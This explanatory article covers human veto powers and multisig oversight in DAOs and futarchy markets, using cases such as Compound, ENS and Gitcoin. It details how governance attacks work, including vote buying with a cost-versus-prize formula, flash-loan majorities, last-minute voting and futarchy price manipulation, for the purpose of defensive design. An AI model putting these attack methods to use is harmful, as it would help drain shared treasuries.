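# Human veto rights and multisig oversight as safeguards for automated or market-driven governance

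## What a human veto over automated decisions is

A human veto over automated decisions is the power of a named person or group to block a decision produced by a vote, a market or an algorithm before software carries it out. The veto holder can only block the decision, not replace it with another.

In most organisations, a person has to carry out each decision and can hesitate or refuse. Automated execution removes that person. Once a result satisfies a fixed rule, software carries it out without further human approval. The best-documented cases are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose funds and rules sit in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Members usually steer a DAO by token voting, in which a person's votes increase with the number of the DAO's tokens they hold. People can therefore buy votes by buying tokens, and many DAOs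 let a few people stop an outcome.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a veto at Venus, a crypto lending service. Most of the votes backed a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. The central difficulty with vetoes is that the same power could have blocked a sound reform just as easily. Each use may also reduce the organisation's credibility, meaning participants' justified belief that the result of a vote will take effect as the rules promise.

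### One proposal, from submission to execution

OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to ready-made code for running a DAO, uses the example of a software team seeking a grant from a DAO's treasury. The team's proposal contains a description for people to read and an instruction for the software to run, in this case to transfer a stated sum to the team's wallet. Only the instruction has any effect, even though voters may read only the description.

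Timetables vary. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, documents one with convenient round numbers. Compound has since replaced the voting contract (a program on the blockchain) that used this timetable, but the newer contract follows the same main steps in the same order.

To submit its grant proposal, the team needs 25,000 votes in COMP, Compound's token. It can use its own votes or those delegated by other holders, who keep their tokens. This is the earliest point at which a person could stop the grant, but the rules give nobody the power to reject a submission. Any account above the threshold can put a proposal to a vote.

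A two-day review follows. When it ends, the contract records how many votes each account has, and voting opens for three days. The proposal passes if a majority is in favour and at least 400,000 votes are in favour, so a vote of 390,000 to 0 would fail. The team can withdraw its proposal at any time before execution, and anyone can cancel it if the team's votes drop below the threshold. The standard code in OpenZeppelin's *Governance* lets the proposer cancel only before voting starts. Some DAOs also have a veto holder who can block a proposal during the vote.

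If the grant passes, it enters a timelock, a mandatory delay between approval and execution that lasts two days at Compound. Anyone can then send the transaction that triggers the transfer, and no treasurer has to agree. The whole process takes at least a week.

A veto holder who waits for the final result can act only during the timelock. According to OpenZeppelin, this delay lets people who dislike a decision take their money out of the system or argue their case to whoever has the power to cancel. Once the transfer has run, a veto can't undo it, and getting the money back takes either a wider power or the team's goodwill.

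The power to cancel usually belongs to a multisig, an account that acts only when at least m of its n key holders sign. In a 3-of-5 multisig, any three signers can act, so a thief with one stolen key or a single malicious signer can do nothing alone, and the account still works when two signers are unavailable. But any n − m + 1 signers can block an action by not signing. If three of the five signers are absent or refuse to sign, the multisig can't cancel bad proposals.

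Compound has had a veto holder at some times and not at others. OpenZeppelin's (2020) review of the first voting contract describes a "guardian" account that could cancel any proposal not yet executed. By July 2024, according to Pahari and colleagues, Compound had no such veto holder, and it suffered a token-acquisition attack, in which someone buys or borrows enough votes to pass a proposal that enriches them. Token holders then created a new "proposal guardian" and gave the role to a multisig. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which passed, lets the multisig keep the role until February 2030.

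### When a market decides

Some DAOs use decision markets instead of votes, a system of government called futarchy. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes running a country this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and a policy would become law when the betting clearly favoured it. Hanson argues that democracies often adopt policies that informed people already know are bad, and that a betting market pays those people to share what they know, while uninformed bettors lose money.

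Futarchy needs two markets for each proposal, one that applies if it passes and one that applies if it fails. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) gives the example of a bank bailout in *An Introduction to Futarchy*. Each market trades a token that pays one dollar for every trillion dollars of GDP ten years later. Over two weeks of trading, the "yes" token averages $24.94 and the "no" token $26.20. Traders therefore expect a larger economy without the bailout, so it is rejected. All trades in the "yes" market are then reversed, and holders of "no" tokens receive their payout after ten years.

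The design depends on voiding the trades in the branch that does not occur. Someone who buys "yes" can lose money only if the bailout happens, so the buyer has reason to consider only that case. The result is a conditional price, which is the price of an asset in trades that count only if a stated event occurs.

A DAO can use the price of its own token as the measure of success, which saves it from having to define welfare. Take the grant again, and suppose that the token averages $1.03 in the market where the grant passes and $1.00 in the market where it fails. Futarchies usually require a passing margin as well. With a margin m, the proposal passes if

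P(pass) ≥ (1 + m) × P(fail).

The examples in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, use a margin of 2%, and one in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses 3%. With a 2% margin, the threshold is $1.02 and the grant passes. If the price in the "pass" market had been $1.01, the grant would have failed, even though traders expected it to do a little good. A trader who spent $103 on 100 tokens in that market keeps the tokens if the grant passes and gets the $103 back if it fails.

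The margin is there because prices are noisy and most decisions barely affect them. Buterin imagines an analyst who can predict a company's share price only to within $2.50 either way, while the chief executive contributes about eight cents to that price. A trader who bets on the eight cents also takes on the risk of the whole company, so Buterin concludes that futarchy suits large decisions much better than small ones. Hanson's later post *Futarchy Details* suggests fitting a model of the noise to the two prices and approving the proposal only if the gap between them is unlikely to be chance. Averaging the prices over days also helps because it gives other traders time to bet against anyone who is pushing a price, although attackers have ways around this.

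Buterin thought futarchy was safer in DAOs than in governments, partly because the proposed version decided only who should receive each round's newly issued tokens, so the worst outcome was one wasted batch. Actual futarchies control more than that. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain that began in November 2023, uses its own market to govern its token issuance, treasury and fees. It had run 62 market decisions for nine DAOs by early 2025, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*.

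As with a vote, people can stop a proposal in a futarchy before it is admitted, during trading, or between the result and its execution. In a disclosure document, MetaDAO states that the market makes all decisions and that individuals hold no privileged governance roles. Elsewhere the document lists a multisig (3-of-6 on one page and 3-of-5 on another) that can remove proposals, cancel them and upgrade the code, under the direction of the company that develops the platform. These powers are hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. MetaDAO says it plans to abolish the upgrade and administrative powers eventually.

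### Five powers that share a name

MetaDAO's multisig has at least three different powers that people might call a veto. It helps to distinguish five powers.

**Refusing entry.** A gatekeeper decides which proposals reach the vote or the market. In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only trusted insiders can submit proposals. At Maker, another lending service, anyone can submit one, but the official voting site displays only those that the core team puts forward. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that market-run DAOs currently need such reviewers, but acknowledges that reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through while blocking the counter-proposals. A refused proposal also gets no tally, so nobody learns whether it would have won.

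A veto in the strict sense is the power to cancel a decision. OpenZeppelin's standard code lets a DAO appoint a guardian who can cancel a proposal at any stage before execution. The code identifies each proposal by a fingerprint of its contents, including the description, and rejects exact duplicates. Supporters can therefore resubmit a cancelled proposal by rewording its description, but it needs a new vote and the guardian can cancel it again.

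**Pausing.** A pause switches off some of a system's functions for everyone, whether or not a proposal is pending. Compound's "pause guardian" can halt new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral). It cannot stop people from withdrawing money or repaying loans, and it cannot lift the pause. Compound wanted this power alongside its timelock because the two-day delay protects users from a bad administrator but also keeps an honest one from reacting to a bug that someone could exploit within minutes (OpenZeppelin, 2019).

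**Freezing or moving assets.** A freeze stops particular holdings from changing hands, while the power to move assets allows someone to take them. MetaDAO has given up the authority to freeze its META token. A DAO can also grant the power to move assets by accident. OpenZeppelin warns that any account, other than the voting contract, that can schedule actions in the timelock may be able to access funds that should require a vote.

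**Changing the code** is potentially the widest of the five powers, because someone who can replace the program can often write the other four into it. If a DAO's veto holders can upgrade its contracts but the DAO reports only their power to cancel, it has understated what they can do.

Pausing a protocol, moving assets and changing code without a vote are better described as emergency powers than as vetoes. A group that holds a veto or emergency powers through a multisig is often called a security council. One group may hold several powers at once, so knowing that a multisig "has a veto" gives little information about what it can do. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) lists four powers for Compound's multisig: pausing the protocol, letting chosen accounts submit proposals without the usual threshold, setting borrowing limits in an older version of the service, and cancelling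 malicious proposals.

Multisig signers can also veto a proposal by doing nothing, even if no rule gives them a veto. Many DAOs vote off-chain on the website Snapshot, where voting is free, but a multisig must carry out the result before any money moves. If the signers don't act, the proposal dies. With a 3-of-5 multisig, three idle signers are enough to block it. This silent veto is harder to spot than a formal one because inaction looks the same as an ordinary delay, whereas OpenZeppelin's standard code publishes a notice whenever someone cancels a proposal.

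Two DAOs, CoW and SuperRare, have a way to bypass their signers. Anyone can declare the result of a vote and post collateral to back it. If somebody disputes the declaration, token holders of a different project decide the dispute, and the losing side forfeits its collateral. This limits the signers' power to block a result by not acting, but it leaves the final decision to outsiders.

### How common vetoes are

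The 48 DAOs come from a census by Pahari and colleagues, the most useful count available. They took the Ethereum DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024, excluding those in which only a small circle could participate and those that had held no vote in the previous six months. They read each DAO's documentation and published contract code, and collected its voting records from the blockchain and Snapshot.

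| Finding | DAOs |
|---|---|
| Votes on-chain, with automated execution | 24 |
| Votes off-chain, with a trusted party to carry out the result | 24 |
| Someone can cancel a proposal after submission | 38 |
| On-chain, with a designated veto authority | 11 |
| No oversight of any kind | 15 |

The figure of 38 overstates how many DAOs deliberately set up a veto. It includes all 24 off-chain DAOs, where someone has to execute each decision and can therefore cancel it. The other 14 are on-chain, but in three of them only the proposer can cancel, which doesn't protect against a malicious proposer. So fewer than half of the DAOs with automated execution had chosen someone to stop a bad result.

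The last two rows add up to 26, two more than the number of on-chain DAOs, probably because Lido and Frax each run two voting processes, one with a veto authority and one without. In their lighter processes, a proposal passes unless enough token holders vote against it, which gives voters something close to a veto.

Nine of the on-chain DAOs had no delay between approval and execution, and the others waited between one and three days. Without a delay, a veto holder has to act before voting ends, and an attacker can leave almost no time for that by casting the decisive votes in the last minutes.

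These numbers cover large Ethereum DAOs, not futarchies on Solana or small organisations. The sample dates from May 2024, and some of the DAOs have changed their rules since. The census includes one of these later changes, since it lists Compound with a veto authority that Compound's token holders created only after the attack of July 2024.

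## Identifying the decisions a veto must stop

Whether a DAO without oversight needs a veto depends on how it could reach a bad result while everyone follows the rules. Voters can approve an honest proposal that contains a mistake. Someone can buy enough votes to pass a proposal that enriches them. In a futarchy, the conditional prices can fail to reflect what a proposal is worth. A veto holder who is good at catching one of these problems may be useless against another, since finding a coding error takes different skills from noticing that a stranger has been buying up tokens.

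### Honest mistakes

In early 2024, a proposal at Compound would have sent 2,400 COMP to Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, but its code gave the token's address on Base, a different network. According to OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi*, the transfer would have run without an error and left about $120,000 in tokens permanently stuck. OpenZeppelin, which reviews Compound's security, noticed the address during a routine check. The sponsor voluntarily cancelled the proposal, so Compound didn't need a veto holder to stop it.

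A worse mistake got through in September 2021. Proposal 62, an upgrade to how Compound distributes COMP rewards, passed with broad support, according to Compound's newsletter. Within hours of its execution, a bug let some users claim far more than they had earned, putting $80 million in COMP at risk (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, 2021). Any correction had to go through the normal process, which takes at least seven days, and the fix did not run until October 9. Users returned 163,000 COMP, worth about $50 million, according to Blockworks.

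A veto would have prevented this only if someone had found the bug before execution. After execution, Compound needed an emergency power to switch off the rewards.

A sound proposal can also become a bad one while it waits. Pahari and colleagues give changed market conditions as a reason to cancel a proposal, and count nine that Aave, another lending service, cancelled after they had passed. They don't say why Aave cancelled them.

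Honest voters sometimes approve a dishonest proposal. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes an attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a close copy of a proposal that voters had already accepted, but added the ability to delete its own code. After the proposal passed, the attacker deleted the code and replaced it with a malicious program. A reviewer who read every line during the vote would have found the self-destruct feature but not the program later used for the theft, and would have had to know that the feature alone was reason enough to refuse.

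### Comparing the cost of winning with the prize

For purchased votes, a designer can start with a simple test: could someone win a vote for less than the vote would let them take? A token-acquisition attack pays if

V > L + F,

where V is the value of everything that a passed proposal could hand to the attacker, L is the loss on the tokens bought for the vote, and F is the cost of fees and of interest on borrowed tokens. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so L is usually well below their purchase price. Most published estimates use the purchase price anyway, which makes attacks look more expensive than they are.

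Shutter DAO failed even this lenient version of the test. Its quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs, was 30 million tokens, which cost about $100,000. Its treasury held more than $3 million in stablecoins (tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar), so a successful attacker would have made about 30 times the outlay. There was no timelock, and anyone with a single token could submit unlimited proposals, so voters would have had to defeat every malicious one.

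Security researchers bought nearly 3 million tokens in three days to test whether the market could supply the 30 million an attacker would need. They estimated that an attacker could collect that many in one to two months. They published the weakness only after voting had opened on a proposal to create a veto, because any attack prompted by the news would need its own three-day vote, which would end after the vote on the veto.

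The $100,000 pays only for the quorum. Winning would cost more if other holders voted against the attacker, so the 30-fold return depends on them not noticing the attack. Turnout is often low enough to make this realistic. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders voted with an average of 5% of the token supply. At Synthetify, a dormant DAO on Solana, an attacker submitted more than 20 dummy proposals over two months, saw that nobody else voted on any of them, and then passed one that took the funds.

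ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, is a less clear case. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council* estimated that an attack could return up to three times the money spent on it, as in December 2023. The attack was still profitable even though ENS had already assigned 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals. Voters then approved a council with a veto. But Feichtinger and colleagues' figures for the end of March 2024 suggest that ENS was safe, because its treasury, excluding its own token, was worth only about 10% of its delegated votes. The two calculations use different dates and may count different assets, and the estimate of a profitable attack comes from the person who proposed the council. Token prices and delegations also change quickly, so a DAO can pass the test in one quarter and fail it in the next.

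The value an attacker could gain is easy to undercount. The same dataset lists Compound's treasury at about 1% of the value of its delegated votes, four months before a group won a vote for $24 million of Compound's tokens. The calculation presumably left out the reserve that the group's proposal drew on. V should cover everything the voting contract controls, including any power to create new tokens. At Build Finance in February 2022, an attacker who had won a vote created new tokens and sold them on exchanges for the equivalent of $470,000.

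The cost of winning a vote can also be close to zero. Beanstalk, a stablecoin issuer, lost about $182 million in April 2022 to an attacker who used a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain a two-thirds majority, and immediately executed a malicious proposal through an emergency function. A veto holder would have had no time to act. A veto can help a DAO with this weakness only if the voting rules include a delay.

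In six of the 26 DAOs, at least one holder already owned more tokens than all the delegated votes combined. Such a holder could delegate the tokens and win without buying more.

### The Compound vote of July 2024

On May 6, 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large trader known as Humpy, asked Compound for 92,000 COMP to invest in the group's own product, goldCOMP. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin issued a warning the next day. The proposer had just received more than 228,000 delegated votes from five wallets, whose tokens all came from the exchange Bybit. With the proposer's own votes, the group had 325,333, or 81% of the 400,000 needed for a quorum. The warning worked, and 88% of the nearly 807,000 votes went against the proposal.

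The group tried again on July 15. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), a page on a DAO voting site, records 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against. The Golden Boys therefore used only about a third of the votes Lewellen had traced in May. alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, think the group wanted to see how many votes its opponents could gather. This fits what happened next, though it is a guess about motive.

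The third proposal, on July 24, asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Lewellen pointed out that voting ran from Thursday night to Sunday, when many delegates were likely to be away. Pahari and colleagues later found that 29 wallets linked to the proposal had obtained about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges over four months, and that the group behind the proposal had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Members of Compound's forum still believed the group had about 325,000.

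Supporters cast 563,591 of their 682,191 votes in the last 34 minutes. Before that, the proposal had at most 118,600 votes in favour, almost exactly the total from the failed attempt nine days earlier. Anyone who checked the count that Sunday before then would have seen what looked like the same proposal failing again. The last large vote came eight minutes before the end. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) gives the result as 682,191 to 633,636, a margin of 48,555.

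Pahari and colleagues blame voter apathy as well as the late votes, and say that fewer people opposed each new attempt. The vote counts only partly support this, because opposition fell from about 710,000 votes in May to 578,660 in mid-July, then rose to 633,636 on the third proposal. The level of opposition in May would still have been enough to defeat that proposal.

The vote also shows that the purchase price of tokens is a poor measure of an attack's cost, because the group still owned its tokens after it won. At about $48 a token, the 564,000 COMP from the exchanges was worth about $27 million, so the attack would have looked unprofitable to a designer who compared that figure with the $24 million the group was asking for. COMP fell by nearly 7% in the next day, a paper loss of about $1.9 million. Selling that many tokens would have pushed the price down further, but the loss was still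 far below $24 million.

Humpy denied that this was theft. The money would go into a contract that allowed only a few actions, and according to the text on Tally, only Compound's voters would be able to switch the contract from investing to withdrawing. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes at Compound, replied that the Golden Boys' multisig would still have to carry out any withdrawal, so Compound couldn't recover the money on its own. A veto holder would therefore have been judging a disputed investment on bad terms rather than an open theft. The hidden tokens and last-minute votes would have been the stronger grounds for cancelling it.

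But as long as the Golden Boys kept their votes, only the proposer could cancel the proposal. Within about an hour of the result, a delegate submitted a counter-proposal to put the timelock under the control of a community multisig. Compound's contract would record voting power for that proposal about 44 hours after submission, a few hours before the $24 million could move, so the group could not have used the tokens it had just won to vote on it. But the counter-proposal could not have taken effect until days after the transfer. alextnetto.eth and colleagues calculated that the transfer would have raised the group's share of all COMP from 6% to 11%. An 11% share is about 1.1 million votes, and turnout at Compound had not reached a million since December 2022.

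The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reports that Humpy agreed on July 30 to withdraw the proposal in return for a planned product that would pay 30% of Compound's new reserves each year to holders who lock up their COMP. OpenZeppelin lists the $24 million among the assets it helped to protect. Its warnings probably strengthened the opposition, but the proposal ended because Humpy agreed to the deal.

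Compound's voters then created the proposal guardian through Proposal 303. They must renew its power periodically, as cylon, PGov and RexShinka note in *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (2025). Compound Foundation describes the role as a way to cancel proposals that are malicious or "technically unsound". That would include a proposal with a bug like the one in Proposal 62, if anyone found the bug in time.

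### The record of attacks

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 real incidents at DAOs by searching the web and asking experts. Pahari and colleagues classed 16 of them as governance attacks, meaning that different governance rules would have prevented them. Six of the 16 exploited a bug in the voting contract, and ten were token-acquisition attacks. Five of the ten token-acquisition attacks failed, and Pahari and colleagues say that in each case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the five that succeeded hit Yuan Finance, where the veto holder didn't cancel the proposal.

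Six cases are far too few to establish how often a veto works, although it worked in five of them. Even if they were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 36% to more than 99%. The sample is also biased, because a web search finds only attacks that somebody wrote about. It misses attackers who saw a veto and went elsewhere, and suspicious proposals that a team removed without telling anyone. The list also leaves out sound proposals that veto holders blocked, so it can't be used to measure the harm vetoes do.

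Another problem with "in each case" is that Pahari and colleagues don't list the ten attacks, and not every failed attack in the original survey fits their description. The attack on Yam Finance does fit, because in July 2022 the Yam team cancelled a proposal whose false description hid an attempt to take control of a $3.1 million treasury. So does the cancelled takeover at Venus, where the proposer had promised supporters about $29 million in tokens.

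The attacks on Indexed Finance, which managed crypto portfolios, are poor examples of decisions a veto must stop. Voters narrowly defeated the first attacker in November 2023, partly because the attacker had bought too few tokens. A second attacker bought more, but by then members had proposed to permanently lock the DAO's tokens, and their proposal would have executed first. Nobody wanted the tokens locked, so the two sides negotiated without any veto holder taking part, and the attacker left with about $10,000.

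The cases support the claim that people with the power to refuse have stopped attacks that a vote alone would have let through. It is unknown how often they would do so in future.

### When the market price is wrong

A futarchy decides by market prices instead of votes, so someone can try to sway a decision by spending money to move the price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted in August 2026, describes five ways a proposal can win in the market without being worth its cost. These are theoretical examples, not recorded attacks.

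| Name in the post | What the proposer does | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance-contingent delivery | Props up the price of a useful proposal and does the work only if propping up the price becomes more expensive | Enforceable duty to deliver |
| Bag-holder extraction | Buys "pass" tokens to push through a payment to themselves | Let people who hold no tokens bet against the proposal |
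| Proposal convexity maximisation | Submits before a key fact is known, so that the price reflects the favourable case | Sometimes decide at random |
| Counter-manipulation deterrence | Leaves out details, so that sceptics are afraid to bet against the proposal | Reject vague proposals |
| Fail-branch sabotage | Threatens to harm the DAO if the proposal fails | Reject or penalise threats |

Bag-holder extraction is the closest to a purchased vote. In the post's example, a proposer asks a DAO to pay $1 million to the proposer's own consulting company for work that the DAO doesn't need. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. With a passing margin of 2%, the proposer has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02, which means buying every token that others offer below that price. Each one costs $0.04 more than it is worth. The attack therefore pays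 as long as

$0.04 × tokens sold to the proposer < $1 million,

and the break-even point is 25 million tokens. If other traders sell only 10 million, the proposer spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. If the proposal fails, the market reverses the trades and the proposer has lost only the cost of submitting it.

If the payment accounts for the whole 2% fall in value, the DAO has 50 million tokens in total, so holders would have to sell half of them to reach 25 million. Many won't, even if they dislike the proposal, because selling a "pass" token means giving up their stake in the DAO if the proposal passes. A holder who expects the token to do well in the long run may prefer to put up with a 2% loss.

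Proposal convexity maximisation needs no manipulation of the price at all. A proposer asks for $600,000 for a growth campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will join in. With the exchange, the campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders. Without it, the campaign is worth $100,000. The chance that the exchange joins is 20%, so the expected value is

0.2 × $1.2 million + 0.8 × $0.1 million − $0.6 million = −$280,000.

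In this example, $300,000 of value moves the token price by 1%. If the DAO were certain to approve the campaign, the token would trade at about $0.991, below the $1.02 required. But trades in the "pass" market count only if the proposal passes. If traders expect it to pass mainly when the exchange has joined, they price the token as if the exchange has joined. In that case the DAO gains $600,000 and the token is worth $1.02, so the proposal passes.

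This kind of selection can be harmless. If the news always came out before trading closed, the DAO would correctly fund the campaign only when the exchange had joined. The DAO loses when trading closes before the news comes out and the price still reflects the hopeful case. By the post's own account, its calculation exaggerates the effect, because as more bad versions pass, passing becomes weaker evidence that the exchange has joined, and traders pay less for "pass" tokens. The post argues that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

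### Whether traders correct the price

Hanson responds to the fear of manipulation by arguing that other traders can profit from a manipulator. Someone who pays $1.02 for a token worth $0.98 gives the seller four cents, and the prospect of that profit attracts people to study the proposal. Hanson and Ryan Oprea formalized this idea in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). When other traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants, manipulation can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the rewards for becoming informed.

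Some experiments support this. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some participants in a laboratory market an incentive to distort the price. The price was no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

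Other experiments found that manipulation can distort prices. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could make a laboratory market's prices useless. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made trades that randomly shifted prices in 817 online markets. The effects had faded after 60 days but were still visible. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and more trading.

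These results suggest that Hanson's reply holds in a busy market where traders can work out the fair price, have enough money to act on it, and can bet against a proposal without owning the token. A small DAO's market may meet none of these conditions. The manipulator's budget also matters, because a proposer who stands to gain $1 million can afford to lose more than someone who only wants to mislead forecasters.

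Vagueness can deter traders from betting against a proposal even when they think it is probably bad. In the post's example, a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a secretive proposal is bad. Selling a million "pass" tokens would earn $26,000 if the sceptic is right, but lose $60,000 if the secret details turn out to be good. The expected result is a loss of $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't sell.

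In other cases a bad proposal passes even though the prices are accurate. The post imagines a company that wants a $500,000 grant worth only $100,000 to the DAO, and threatens to withdraw its services if it doesn't get it. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965. The "pass" price of $0.99 is then more than 2% higher, so the grant passes. Traders have judged both outcomes correctly, so more informed trading wouldn't stop the DAO from paying off a blackmailer, but a person who refused to admit such proposals would.

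One commenter on the post doubted that extraction would be so cheap in practice. The commenter argued that if a DAO approves one proposal that drains 1% or 2% of its value, its token will fall by much more than that, because holders will expect more such proposals. The commenter recalled someone asking Kleros, a DAO that settles disputes, for an unneeded job at above-market pay. Had the request passed, the commenter would have valued Kleros's token 5–10% lower.

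In the $1 million example, a 5% discount raises the proposer's loss to $0.07 a token, so buying 10 million tokens costs $700,000 and the attack is still profitable. A 10% discount raises the cost to $1.2 million, and the attack loses money. The break-even discount is 8%, so the objection holds only near the top of the commenter's range, unless the discount also persuades more holders to sell. The post's author replied that many holders still wouldn't sell, and that one bad approval need not make the next more likely, since each proposal faces the same margin. The second point seems too strong. If a proposal passes because too few people trade against it, too few will probably trade against a similar one next month.

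The main technical alternative is randomised execution, which the post takes from the blogger Dynomight. In most cases, chosen at random, the DAO follows the market's recommendation but cancels all the trades. In the rest, the trades stand and the DAO decides by lottery. Traders make or lose money only when the lottery decides, and a pass by lottery isn't evidence of good news, so the bias in the campaign example disappears.

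But the remedy also seriously weakens the deterrent against manipulating the price. Suppose the lottery covers 10% of proposals and passes half of them. The proposer who wants $1 million now loses money on overpriced tokens only 5% of the time, so the expected loss falls from $0.04 to $0.002 a token. Propping up the price raises the chance of payment from 5% to 95%, which is worth $900,000. The proposer could therefore buy up to 450 million tokens before expecting to lose money overall, compared with 25 million without the lottery. That is nine times as many tokens as the DAO has. Sellers also risk less on each token and might sell more, but they would tie up their money for a twentieth of the expected profit. The lottery would also give any proposal that gets into the market a 5% chance of passing, however bad it was.

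So randomisation makes it more important that someone decides what may enter. The post reaches a similar view for a different reason. Its author knows of no defence except human review that could deal with all five failures, and invites others to find one. The argument is persuasive for small markets and for threats, but nobody has yet tested it for a large market with plenty of informed money on both sides.

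### Gitcoin moves its treasury

Pahari and colleagues named Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, as one of seven DAOs with the same three flaws as Compound: anyone could buy votes, nothing prevented last-minute voting, and nobody could stop a bad proposal. In March 2024, Gitcoin's treasury, excluding its own token, was worth about 41% as much as its delegated votes. Only about a third of those votes were usually cast, so an attacker might have been able to buy enough votes to win for no more than the treasury was worth.

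In April 2026 chvax.eth, in *[GITCOIN] [SECURITY] Emergency Governance*, announced that Gitcoin's liquid assets were moving to a 4-of-5 multisig without the usual vote. The DAO had arranged this in advance with the Gitcoin Foundation, its legal entity. The notice gave the lack of a veto as the main reason. A vote would have revealed the weakness to attackers and given them time to submit a proposal that nobody could cancel. The closure of Tally, the website Gitcoin used for voting, added to the urgency.

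The foundation's rules forbid it to allocate or distribute the treasury without a resolution from the DAO. The notice argued that this was a transfer into protective custody, and so neither an allocation nor a distribution. It called the arrangement temporary and promised spending limits, longer delays and an eventual return to automated execution, but it set no date.

Gitcoin's insiders may well have been right about the danger, but a veto would have let them only cancel a malicious proposal, whereas the multisig holds the money. Token holders can still vote, but their votes are now instructions to five signers, any two of whom can block a payment by declining to sign.

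## Choosing what veto holders can do, and how fast

Gitcoin had no veto, so it handed its liquid assets to five signers. A designer who starts earlier can grant much less power. The designer has to decide what veto holders may do, how much of the system their action affects, and how long they have to act before a decision takes effect. ENS also feared that someone could buy a vote and take its treasury, but it chose a much narrower power.

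### A contract that can only cancel

In early 2024 ENS already had a two-day timelock with a cancel function, but the function was useless in an attack. AvsA (2024), in *[Temp Check] Enable CANCEL role on the DAO*, explained that only the DAO could call it, which required passing another proposal with its own vote and two-day wait. By then the attacker would have the money.

ENS's timelock has a single permission, the proposer role, that lets its holder both cancel queued actions and queue new ones. If a multisig held that role so it could cancel proposals, its signers could also skip the vote and queue a transfer of the treasury to themselves. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council* called this "overly broad" and proposed placing a small contract between the multisig and the timelock. The contract holds the full role, but it only lets the signers cancel queued proposals.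 Voters approved this design in July 2024.

This limits what a thief could gain. Someone who stole enough keys to act for the council couldn't take any money, but they could cancel every proposal, including any attempt to remove the contract, until the power expired after two years. alextnetto.eth acknowledged this risk. A thief might demand a ransom to stop, but they would be less certain of getting it than if they could take money directly from the treasury.

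ENS later gave the same multisig two more powers: it can now disable a top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .eth) or a program through which people register .eth names. nick.eth, in *[EP 6.33] [Executable] Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, pointed out that fixing a compromised part of ENS's contracts took a DAO vote of at least nine days. He described the new powers as "negative", in line with the veto, and the DAO can reverse any use of them. In the forum thread *[Executable] Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, a delegate supported the change but objected that it went beyond the council's original mandate and had no expiry date. These are emergency powers, different in kind from the veto, even though the same people hold them and they can only switch things off. Cancelling a proposal leaves ENS working as before, while disabling a registration program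 affects everyone who uses it.

### Written grounds for using it

The contract limits what the council can do, but no code can tell whether a proposal is malicious. ENS therefore wrote down when the council should act. alextnetto.eth's earlier proposal listed four grounds:

- a breach of the ENS constitution
- malicious intent against the DAO's longevity or sustainability
- approval by voters with a direct financial incentive to vote against the DAO's interests to protect their own stake
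- a direct attack on the DAO for the sole benefit of the attacker

The list also covered "similar cases", and the proposal said it was not exhaustive.

The loose wording caused trouble in June 2026, during an argument over a proposal about the ENS Foundation, the DAO's legal entity. According to a comment in *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council*, a council member had promised to veto the proposal if it passed without wide support from delegates outside ENS Labs, the company that develops ENS. The commenter objected that a valid vote on a legitimate proposal isn't an attack. Another participant thought there was a reasonable argument that the grounds about malicious intent and financial incentives applied. The wording doesn't settle who was right, because almost any contested proposal has supporters who stand to gain and opponents who think it will ruin the DAO.

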